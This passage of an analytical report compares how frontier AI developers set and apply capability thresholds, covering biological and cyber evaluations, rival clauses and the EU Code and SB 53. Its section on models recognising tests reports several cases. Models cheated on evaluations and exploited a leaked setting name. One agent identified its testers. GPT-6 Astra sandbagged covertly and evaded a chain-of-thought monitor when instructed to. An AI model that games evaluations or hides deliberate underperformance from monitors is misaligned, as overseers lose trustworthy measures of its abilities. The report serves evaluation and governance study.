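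Trials with people are closer to what the thresholds describe, but they don't always distinguish between companies' models. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial pooled three companies' models, so it can't show whether one company's model was more dangerous than another's.

### Biological determinations since May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The model's *System card* (2025) describes a wide range of tests, including attack-planning trials, virology questions and attempts to get past DNA-synthesis screening. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but did not conclude that it had.

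OpenAI took the same approach that summer. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other tools, and then GPT-5 as High in biology. It did not have definite evidence that either model could enable a novice to make a weapon.

Google DeepMind did not place Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini designed for long reasoning, at its CBRN level.

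| Date | Model | Determination | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | Could not rule out the lower threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | Precaution |
| August and November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro | Not placed at CBRN uplift level 1 | Google DeepMind's own assessment |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Over the threshold for non-novel weapons, under the one for novel weapons | Tests and expert judgment |
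| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Under the threshold for novel weapons | Mostly expert judgment |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, not Critical | Precaution for High, low test scores for Critical |

Astra's High determination was precautionary. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skill and compared most of the scores with those of strong human experts.

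| Test | OpenAI's cut-off | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two cut-offs on its raw scores and three when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI used the second count because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. This is sensible for a safety test, but a company that used raw scores could have found much weaker evidence of capability in the same answers.

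OpenAI decided to "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and added that further laboratory trials might change this. It had given GPT-5 the same label 13 months earlier for a similar reason. Its models improved greatly in between, so two models rated High in biology may differ greatly in ability. The label means only that OpenAI could not show the model was below High and did not think it had reached Critical.

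### Agreement on the higher biological thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both judged that their September 2026 models had not reached their higher biological thresholds, but they based these judgments on very different evidence.

An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's determination for Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. Mythos 5.1 fell short on strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Anthropic also had automated tests, but MCNAIR knew of none introduced for this threshold since May.

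OpenAI relied on four automated tests of biological prediction. In these tests the model had to predict, for example, how a mutation would change a protein or which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. OpenAI set the cut-offs with help from outside experts, and Astra scored below them on all four tests. On the coronavirus test, a version of the model trained not to refuse scored 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75.

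The two companies' conclusions agree, but neither conclusion settles whether a model meets the other company's threshold. A model that predicts mutations poorly could still replace a scarce specialist on a weapons team, which is Anthropic's concern. A model could also be able to make a known agent without human help, even if it gives weak strategic advice to a human team. OpenAI would classify that capability as Critical, but its four prediction tests don't cover it directly.

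OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently at its two levels. It classified Astra as High on uncertain evidence, but did not classify it as Critical because it scored low on four imperfect tests. OpenAI calls several of the Critical cut-offs preliminary and hard to set.

gentic.news argues that a threshold with no warning level before it creates a bias towards "not crossed", because a company needs strong evidence before it declares the worst. Anthropic partly avoided the problem with Mythos 5 by putting protections in place for both weapons thresholds, although it had concluded that the model met only the lower one. The argument also fits OpenAI's biological determination for Astra fairly well. It doesn't fit the cyber determination for the same model, since OpenAI tightened its controls in August when it merely could not rule out Critical.

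### The cyber case of April 2026

AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5, the second model to finish the attack, had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

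GPT-5.5 tied with the version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested in April. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often, but ten attempts are too few to show that it was better. If it and GPT-5.5 were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. GPT-5.5's result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's other tests don't settle the question either. On its six longest single-skill tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Tasks this easy for both models can't show which is stronger. The clearest difference came from a second simulated network, focused on industrial systems. The newer Mythos Preview completed the attack on that network in 3 of 10 attempts,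 and no model had completed it before.

Mythos Preview was probably somewhat more capable overall, but the two models were close enough that they would have fallen on the same side of most thresholds.

OpenAI and Anthropic treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview very differently under their safety frameworks. OpenAI later said it had begun treating models as High in cyber that February, and it rated GPT-5.5 High. Anthropic made no cyber determination for Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy because it had dropped cyber operations from the policy six weeks before announcing the model.

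Anthropic had no threshold that applied to Mythos Preview, but it restricted access to the model more tightly than OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. It treated Mythos Preview as unusually dangerous and gave access only to selected organizations for defensive work. Epoch AI puts the accompanying effort to secure critical software at more than $100 million. OpenAI's rating allowed a wider release of GPT-5.5 as long as its safeguards were good enough.

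Mythos Preview would probably have reached High under OpenAI's framework as well, because AISI saw it discover and exploit flaws on its own. It is much less clear whether it would have reached Critical. That level concerns well-defended systems, and AISI stressed that testing on its undefended network could not show what the model would do against those.

According to Epoch AI, some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. The benchmark results are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous. The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and serious attacks can take months to prepare or discover.

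Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some biological and cyber tasks. Anyone who judged the model's danger from Fable alone would underestimate what the model can do without those safeguards.

### How OpenAI ruled a capability in

OpenAI's Critical determination for Astra is the clearest case of a developer finding positive evidence of a dangerous ability rather than acting on doubt. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had been unable to rule the ability out.

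Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, was not very convincing by itself because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

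These results closely match the threshold's wording because they involve unknown flaws in well-protected software. They are also unlikely to be an artifact of scoring, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Companies can't safely run an equivalent test in biology, which helps explain why biological determinations are so often precautionary.

OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol against the same threshold and rated it High. According to OpenAI, the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but in testing it could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish. In this case, the different determinations probably do reflect a difference in ability.

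Google DeepMind has taken a more gradual approach. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for cyber but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In October 2026, Google gave the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). All three companies have thus withheld strong cyber abilities from the general public at some point, although Anthropic's framework does not call for this and the other two call for it in different circumstances.

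### Why the determinations differ

**Different thresholds** explain the split over GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not have the relevant threshold, so no test result could have led it to a determination under one. Different thresholds also help explain the split over AI research. OpenAI judged Astra to be below High, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Weeks later, Anthropic met its own threshold on the basis of expected progress.

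Some open-weight models get no determination for the same reason. As of June 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai had any capability thresholds. In July, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months before them. If that lag continued, open-weight models released between June and September would have matched the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber.

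xAI's biological limit would be a poor basis for comparison too, because it measures refusals. Meta's tests of models without safeguards should be easier to compare with OpenAI's.

Different tests can lead to different answers even if two thresholds have the same purpose. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google asked how far a model could reduce the cost of a major cyberattack, and worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several example attacks. AISI instead tests whether a model can complete an attack on a simulated network.

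Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 pays for people to study the target. A model that did two-thirds of that work almost free would cut the total cost by about $400,000, a large saving under Google's method. But the same model might complete only the early steps of an attack on AISI's network.

**Different standards of proof** probably matter most for the biological determinations of 2025. Two companies with identical evidence could both think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, yet reach different determinations. A company that applies safeguards unless the chance is below 5% would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, while one that waits until a crossing is more likely than not would treat it as still below.

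Anthropic and OpenAI followed something like the first rule at their lower biological thresholds, whereas Google DeepMind can express doubt through its alert thresholds. "Alert threshold reached" at Google DeepMind and "treated as High" at OpenAI could therefore reflect similar amounts of evidence.

A strict standard of proof reduces false alarms but delays safeguards for models that turn out to be dangerous. The precautionary standard has the opposite effect. Its burden on a company is fairly small when the safeguards only block a narrow set of requests, but much larger when a threshold requires the company to stop training, so companies have a reason to demand more proof at higher levels.

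The simplest explanation for different determinations is that the models have different abilities, but this is often the hardest to establish. Google DeepMind may have judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its biological level because the model was less helpful to attackers than GPT-5. It may also have used harder tests, required more proof or applied a threshold based on expected harm. Readers can't tell from the published determinations alone which of these explanations apply. To find out, an outsider would need to run the same biological tests on both models without their safeguards, then ask each company to apply its threshold to both sets of results.

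### When models recognize or exploit a test

Shared tests are less useful if models behave differently because they are being tested. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another experiment, an AI agent in one of AISI's closed test environments identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial precautions.

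OpenAI found a simpler leak in a biological test that it has since retired. Models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, and they were not supposed to know how many would. Some early versions of its models worked out the number because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true".

A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

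Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of the determination, in a section of its CBRN risk assessment.

A model's score can be too high if it cheats or too low if it fails deliberately. The size of these errors can vary between models, so a comparison of two models may be less reliable than either score alone. Comparisons also depend on the computing budget. AISI capped some tests at 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, and allowed up to 100 million in its simulated networks. Recent models gained the most from the larger budget, so a low cap could hide a difference in capability between an older model and a newer one.

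These problems weaken findings that a model is below a threshold more than findings that it has reached one. OpenAI's determination that Astra was Critical in cyber is fairly secure, because the model could not have faked a working attack on a hardened browser. But OpenAI's finding that Astra was not Critical in biology depends on low scores, and a model can score low either because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't show it.

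## What does a threshold require when rivals do not keep it?

A threshold can require less of a developer once a rival has ignored it. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and Google DeepMind may treat such a model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised only part of what it thinks the whole industry should do. By early December, none of the three had announced relaxing a safeguard because of a rival, though a company could rely on some of these clauses without telling anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some training to improve safety.

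### Two arguments about rivals

Developers appeal to their rivals' conduct in two ways. The marginal-risk argument is that a company's safeguards prevent little harm if attackers can already get the same help from another company's badly protected model, so the company has less reason to protect its own model heavily. The competition argument is that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will end up with the most advanced models. This is a reason to keep developing, but it doesn't justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses rely mainly on the marginal-risk argument, and Anthropic's policy relies mainly on the competition argument.

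The marginal-risk argument works better for misuse than for accidents. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so one careless company can undo much of the protection that other companies' safeguards provide. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk. If a rival has a 10% chance of such an accident and a second company has an independent 1% chance, the second company raises the chance of at least one accident from 10% to 10.9%.

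Google DeepMind seems to recognize this difference. It lists rivals' models as a factor when a model reaches a misuse level, but not when judging deployment safeguards for AI research. OpenAI's clause covers all its categories, including AI self-improvement.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), if the company can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

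These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary reviews. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient partly by considering the "baseline risk from other deployments". This includes other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The strict conditions don't appear in this part of the framework, so a dangerous rival model could lower the level of safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient without a formal adjustment, although critics could reasonably argue that those conditions should still apply.

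Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, April 2026) warns that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For example, securing one model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another company. This warning doesn't release Google DeepMind from any obligation.

Google DeepMind's rule for accepting risk has more practical effect. Under it, the company counts rivals' weak safeguards in favour of a release, and may also accept security below its recommended level if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires OpenAI to do better than the rival, not just match it. Under a rule like Google DeepMind's, three companies with equally mediocre security could each call their own adequate by citing the other two.

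### How practice can slip while the wording stays the same

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose three careful companies each have a model that could help a novice make a weapon. An attacker tries every model, and each company's safeguards fail 2% of the time. The chance that at least one model helps is:

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

A fourth company then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards fail 60% of the time. One of the careful companies considers switching to cheaper safeguards that fail 20% of the time. Before the fourth company's release, that switch would have added 17.3 percentage points to the attacker's chance of getting help. Now it would add only 6.9 points, so the company judges its marginal risk to be small and makes the switch. The other two then do the same.

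| Situation | Chance that at least one model helps | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Three careful companies | 5.9% | – |
| The careless company releases its model | 62.4% | +56.5 points |
| One careful company relaxes | 69.3% | +6.9 points |
| A second relaxes | 74.9% | +5.6 points |
| The third relaxes | 79.5% | +4.6 points |

Each company adds less risk than the one before, so each has a better excuse. Together, the three have made the attacker's chance 17 points higher than it was with the careless company alone. Yet the thresholds haven't changed, all three models still exceed them, and all three companies still apply safeguards they consider sufficient. Phrases such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and Google DeepMind's "acceptable level" can cover both the old safeguards and the new ones, so anyone who compared only the published texts would see no difference.

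The harm could also continue after the fourth company improved its safeguards. If that company's safeguards came to fail only 2% of the time but the others' still failed 20% of the time, the attacker's chance of success would be 49.8%, compared with 7.8% if no company had relaxed its safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would help, because OpenAI would have to tighten its safeguards again as the rival improved. Google DeepMind's rule includes no such condition.

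The example assumes that safeguards fail independently and that attackers try every model. If most attackers used only the model they already had, the fourth company's carelessness would give the others much less excuse to relax their safeguards, because doing so would help attackers who had never tried the fourth company's model.

### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic made its change openly, in the text of its policy. While it still promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, it also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones.

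Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do. It thinks the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk low if every developer followed them, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In version 3.4 (July 2026), the gap between the two lists is widest for the most advanced abilities. Anthropic expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet its industry-wide standard for non-novel weapons and for misaligned systems. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, and for automated research it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

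Appendix A of the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more because of its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its automated research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
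| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These situations leave out what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and one is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Its original promise to pause would have hurt the company most in this case.

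The second situation also leaves open who should go first, because if every developer adopted Anthropic's wording, each would have to be careful only once all the others were. The third situation avoids this problem because Anthropic must catch up if even one competitor has a better safeguard, although it can keep working while it does.

### Would a lone pause backfire?

Anthropic argues in its defence that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

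This argument holds only if the company is more careful than those that would overtake it and its rivals would not slow down too. A company with a long lead might lose little from a short pause, but a long pause when rivals are close could leave it too far behind to compete. Its safety research would then have less influence on the most dangerous models.

The main objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Three companies might all prefer that everyone pause, yet each could continue because it expected the other two to continue. Because companies keep many details of their safeguards secret, each could also believe it was more careful than the other two, though at most one would be right.

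Anthropic also weakened its promise before the problem it feared had happened. It concedes in its July 2026 policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". Preparing early has some merit, since a company that waited for a crisis would have to rewrite its rules under much greater commercial pressure. But Anthropic gave up a firm commitment because of a forecast about its rivals.

Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. A company would then no longer have to judge its rivals' safeguards, or its own, when deciding whether it could be careful without falling behind.

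### What would the public learn?

The companies differ in what they must disclose and in who must approve a decision that relies on rivals' conduct.

| Clause | Disclosure | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: adjustment for a rival's release | Public acknowledgement, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
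| OpenAI: baseline risk in ordinary reviews | No specific duty, beyond its general summaries of deployment decisions | The same |
| Google DeepMind: comparison with similar models | None attached to the comparison | No special approval for the comparison |
| Anthropic: marginal-risk analysis | A comparison with competitors, how it affected the decision, the benefits of proceeding, and efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role |

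On paper, Anthropic's process is the most demanding of the three because it includes approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution to them is small. However, the extra disclosures apply only if Anthropic itself decides that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and partly justifies going ahead by comparison with rivals. Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to announce when one of the three situations it describes applies.

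### Has anyone used these clauses?

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged making an adjustment under its rival clause. Its framework requires it to acknowledge any such adjustment, so this is fairly good evidence that it hasn't made one. It is much weaker evidence that rivals' models haven't affected OpenAI's ordinary reviews, because they could affect a decision there without a separate announcement. Google DeepMind hadn't announced a relaxation either, but its acceptance rule wouldn't require it to.

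OpenAI's most visible changes in 2026 made its safeguards stricter. In August, it reported that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". When OpenAI released Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

Anthropic's August risk report covers both the absolute risk from its models and their marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other developers exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of reporting both. A developer can report marginal risk without using it to justify a decision. For automated research, Anthropic had little need to justify its decision that way, because it and METR both considered the absolute risk low.

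Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

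*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause in pretraining a "very substantial" delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

Nothing in Appendix A clearly required the delay. If US companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. It would also have struggled to show that every relevant competitor could make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic chose to delay anyway. Version 3.1 of its policy had clarified in April that the company could pause even if the policy didn't require it.

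The delay is good evidence that a company can take a costly precaution even if it has made no binding promise and its rivals don't do the same. In this respect it resembles Anthropic's original rule, which made development wait until safeguards caught up. But under that rule, outsiders could have known in advance when a pause was due. This time Anthropic chose the standard and the timing, and it could have chosen not to delay at all.

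Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants legislation to slow the whole field instead. OpenAI also argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and has proposed shared limits that developers could exceed only with adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

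## Are the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 making thresholds alike?

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 are making developers' lists of dangers more alike, but not the levels at which developers act. Both require thresholds, but neither specifies how capable a model must be to cross one. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly dealt with the new rules in separate documents rather than by changing the thresholds in their voluntary frameworks. The clearest sign of legal influence on a voluntary framework is Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, which the company added about two months after the EU published its Code.

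### Which dangers the rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory must do about safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, lists the four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

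SB 53 covers less than the EU Code of Practice. The enacted text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model would materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

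If a criminal directs a cyberattack and uses a model as a hacking assistant, SB 53's cyber category doesn't apply, because a human is in charge. The Code would cover a large attack of this kind, since its cyber category includes making attacks easier for people. SB 53 also doesn't cover 10,000 separate frauds that cost $200,000 each, because the $2 billion total doesn't come from a single incident.

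The table compares the two instruments with the current voluntary frameworks.

| Danger | EU Code | SB 53 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named | Covered | All four kinds | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical |
| Cyberattack | Named | Only without meaningful human oversight | One level | High and Critical | None |
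| Loss of control | Named | Covered | Tracked level | Research categories | Misaligned systems |
| Manipulation | Named | Not covered | Exploratory level | None | None |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Only as a source of loss of control | Not covered by itself | Two levels | High and Critical | One threshold |

All three companies have thresholds for AI research, but neither the Code of Practice nor SB 53 treats it as a separate danger, so these rules can't be the reason the companies share that concern.

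The two instruments also use different baselines. SB 53 excludes the risk from information available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is close to Google DeepMind's baseline, which assumes no generative AI, and it means a company can't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot would have given it too. The Code makes more allowance for other models, exempting a model from its security commitment if at least one model with downloadable weights is more capable.

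### What a threshold must include

The Code requires signatories to define tiers for each of the four named risks, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A signatory must justify its tiers, describe the safeguards each would require, and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests underestimate what the model can do.

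The Code's rule about an unreached tier may already affect OpenAI. Astra reached Critical, the top cyber level in OpenAI's voluntary framework, and the top cyber tier in the company's legal document has almost the same wording. If Astra has also reached that tier, OpenAI needs to add a higher one to comply with the Code. Google DeepMind would have the same problem if one of its models reached the company's only CBRN level or its only cyber level.

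The Code also contains the kind of stopping rule that Anthropic dropped from its voluntary policy in February 2026. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. The rule makes no exception for a company with careless rivals, but each signatory writes its own test of acceptable risk, and that test could take rivals' conduct into account.

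SB 53 is less specific. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk. The thresholds need not be measurable, and one tier is enough. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

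Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This requirement could eventually make thresholds more alike, but only if a standard specified a level of capability rather than just recommending that developers have thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the Act closer to SB 53. It adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states require developers to publish their approach to setting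 catastrophic-risk thresholds. New York will have a dedicated office to administer its law, but it follows California in letting developers set the thresholds.

### Each developer still chooses the level

The figure of 50 people describes the size of the disaster that a company must consider. It does not specify how likely a model must make that disaster before the company acts, so it is not a common threshold.

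Suppose two companies are worried about an attack that would kill 60 people. One strengthens its safeguards when a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of such an attack. The other waits until a model adds 10 points. The expected number of additional deaths each year at each threshold is:

0.001 × 60 = 0.06

0.10 × 60 = 6

The second company tolerates a hundred times as much added risk before it acts, though both companies' thresholds cover the same legally defined catastrophe. SB 53 requires both to explain their approach but allows their thresholds to differ. An EU official could argue that the second company's tier was not "appropriate", the word the Code uses, but the Code contains no figure to settle this.

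CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable under the Code. It sees value in making them decide in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. That benefit is limited, because a signatory may update its framework at any time and doesn't need a confirmed one until two weeks before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore raise a tier shortly before a release, provided it explained the change and could defend the new framework as state of the art.

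SB 53 even gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, because California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 80% on a certain test, while another promises them for any model that gives "meaningful" help to attackers. Both release the same model without the safeguards, and it scores 82%. The state could easily prove that the first company broke its promise, but to prove that the second did, it would have to argue about what "meaningful" means. The Code discourages vagueness by requiring measurable tiers, but it doesn't define "measurable", and it allows companies to estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

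### Have the voluntary frameworks changed?

Google DeepMind's first framework had no threshold for manipulation, but version 3.0 added one in September 2025. That version also had levels related to loss of control, so it addressed all four of the risks named in the Code.

The timing suggests that the Code had some influence, but Google DeepMind could have had its own reasons for concern about manipulation. Signing the Code doesn't by itself lead a company to change its voluntary framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and didn't restore it after signing. Anthropic also signed, and its policy has no manipulation threshold either. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped cyber operations, another of the Code's four named risks, from its policy.

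The Code may have had more influence on security, where it sets a fairly exact minimum. Signatories must plan for insiders and for outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. When Google DeepMind revised its security recommendations in April 2026, it aimed the extra protections for weapons and cyber at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This matches the Code more closely than anything in the capability thresholds does, but RAND had already described similar attackers, so both documents may have drawn on its work.

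Companies are also changing the form of their reports. The Code requires a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model, and Google called its 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon a "Safety & Security Report". Outside templates could spread the Code's structure further. METR based the first version of its example framework mainly on a draft of the Code, and the August 2025 version is organized around the same four risks as the Code. A company that copied the template would also get METR's illustrative levels, so its thresholds might be closer to those of other template users than the law requires.

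There is little sign that thresholds have become more precise. Nearly a year after the Code appeared, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found few numerical thresholds, and no thresholds at all at Mistral, which has signed the Code. Mistral may still have been keeping its commitment, because signatories must give regulators their whole framework but need to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Regulators may therefore be able to compare unpublished tiers.

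### Why some companies keep two documents

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its Preparedness Framework. One likely reason they keep separate legal and voluntary documents is that the two cover different dangers. The Code requires both companies, as signatories, to define risk tiers for cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation, but neither company's voluntary framework has thresholds for all three. Both companies also have thresholds for AI research that go beyond what SB 53 requires.

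The legal and voluntary documents also define harm differently. OpenAI's legal document covers much smaller disasters than its voluntary framework does, and Anthropic's voluntary policy uses no legal definition of catastrophe. A company that combined the two documents would have to use the lower legal figure throughout or say each time which definition applied.

Legal liability probably matters too. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. If the developer's voluntary policy is a separate document, it can presumably revise that policy without triggering the 30-day rule, and break a promise in it without breaching the legal framework. Anthropic's frequent policy revisions in 2026 would have been riskier if California could have enforced each new promise. Voluntary promises still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or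 misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

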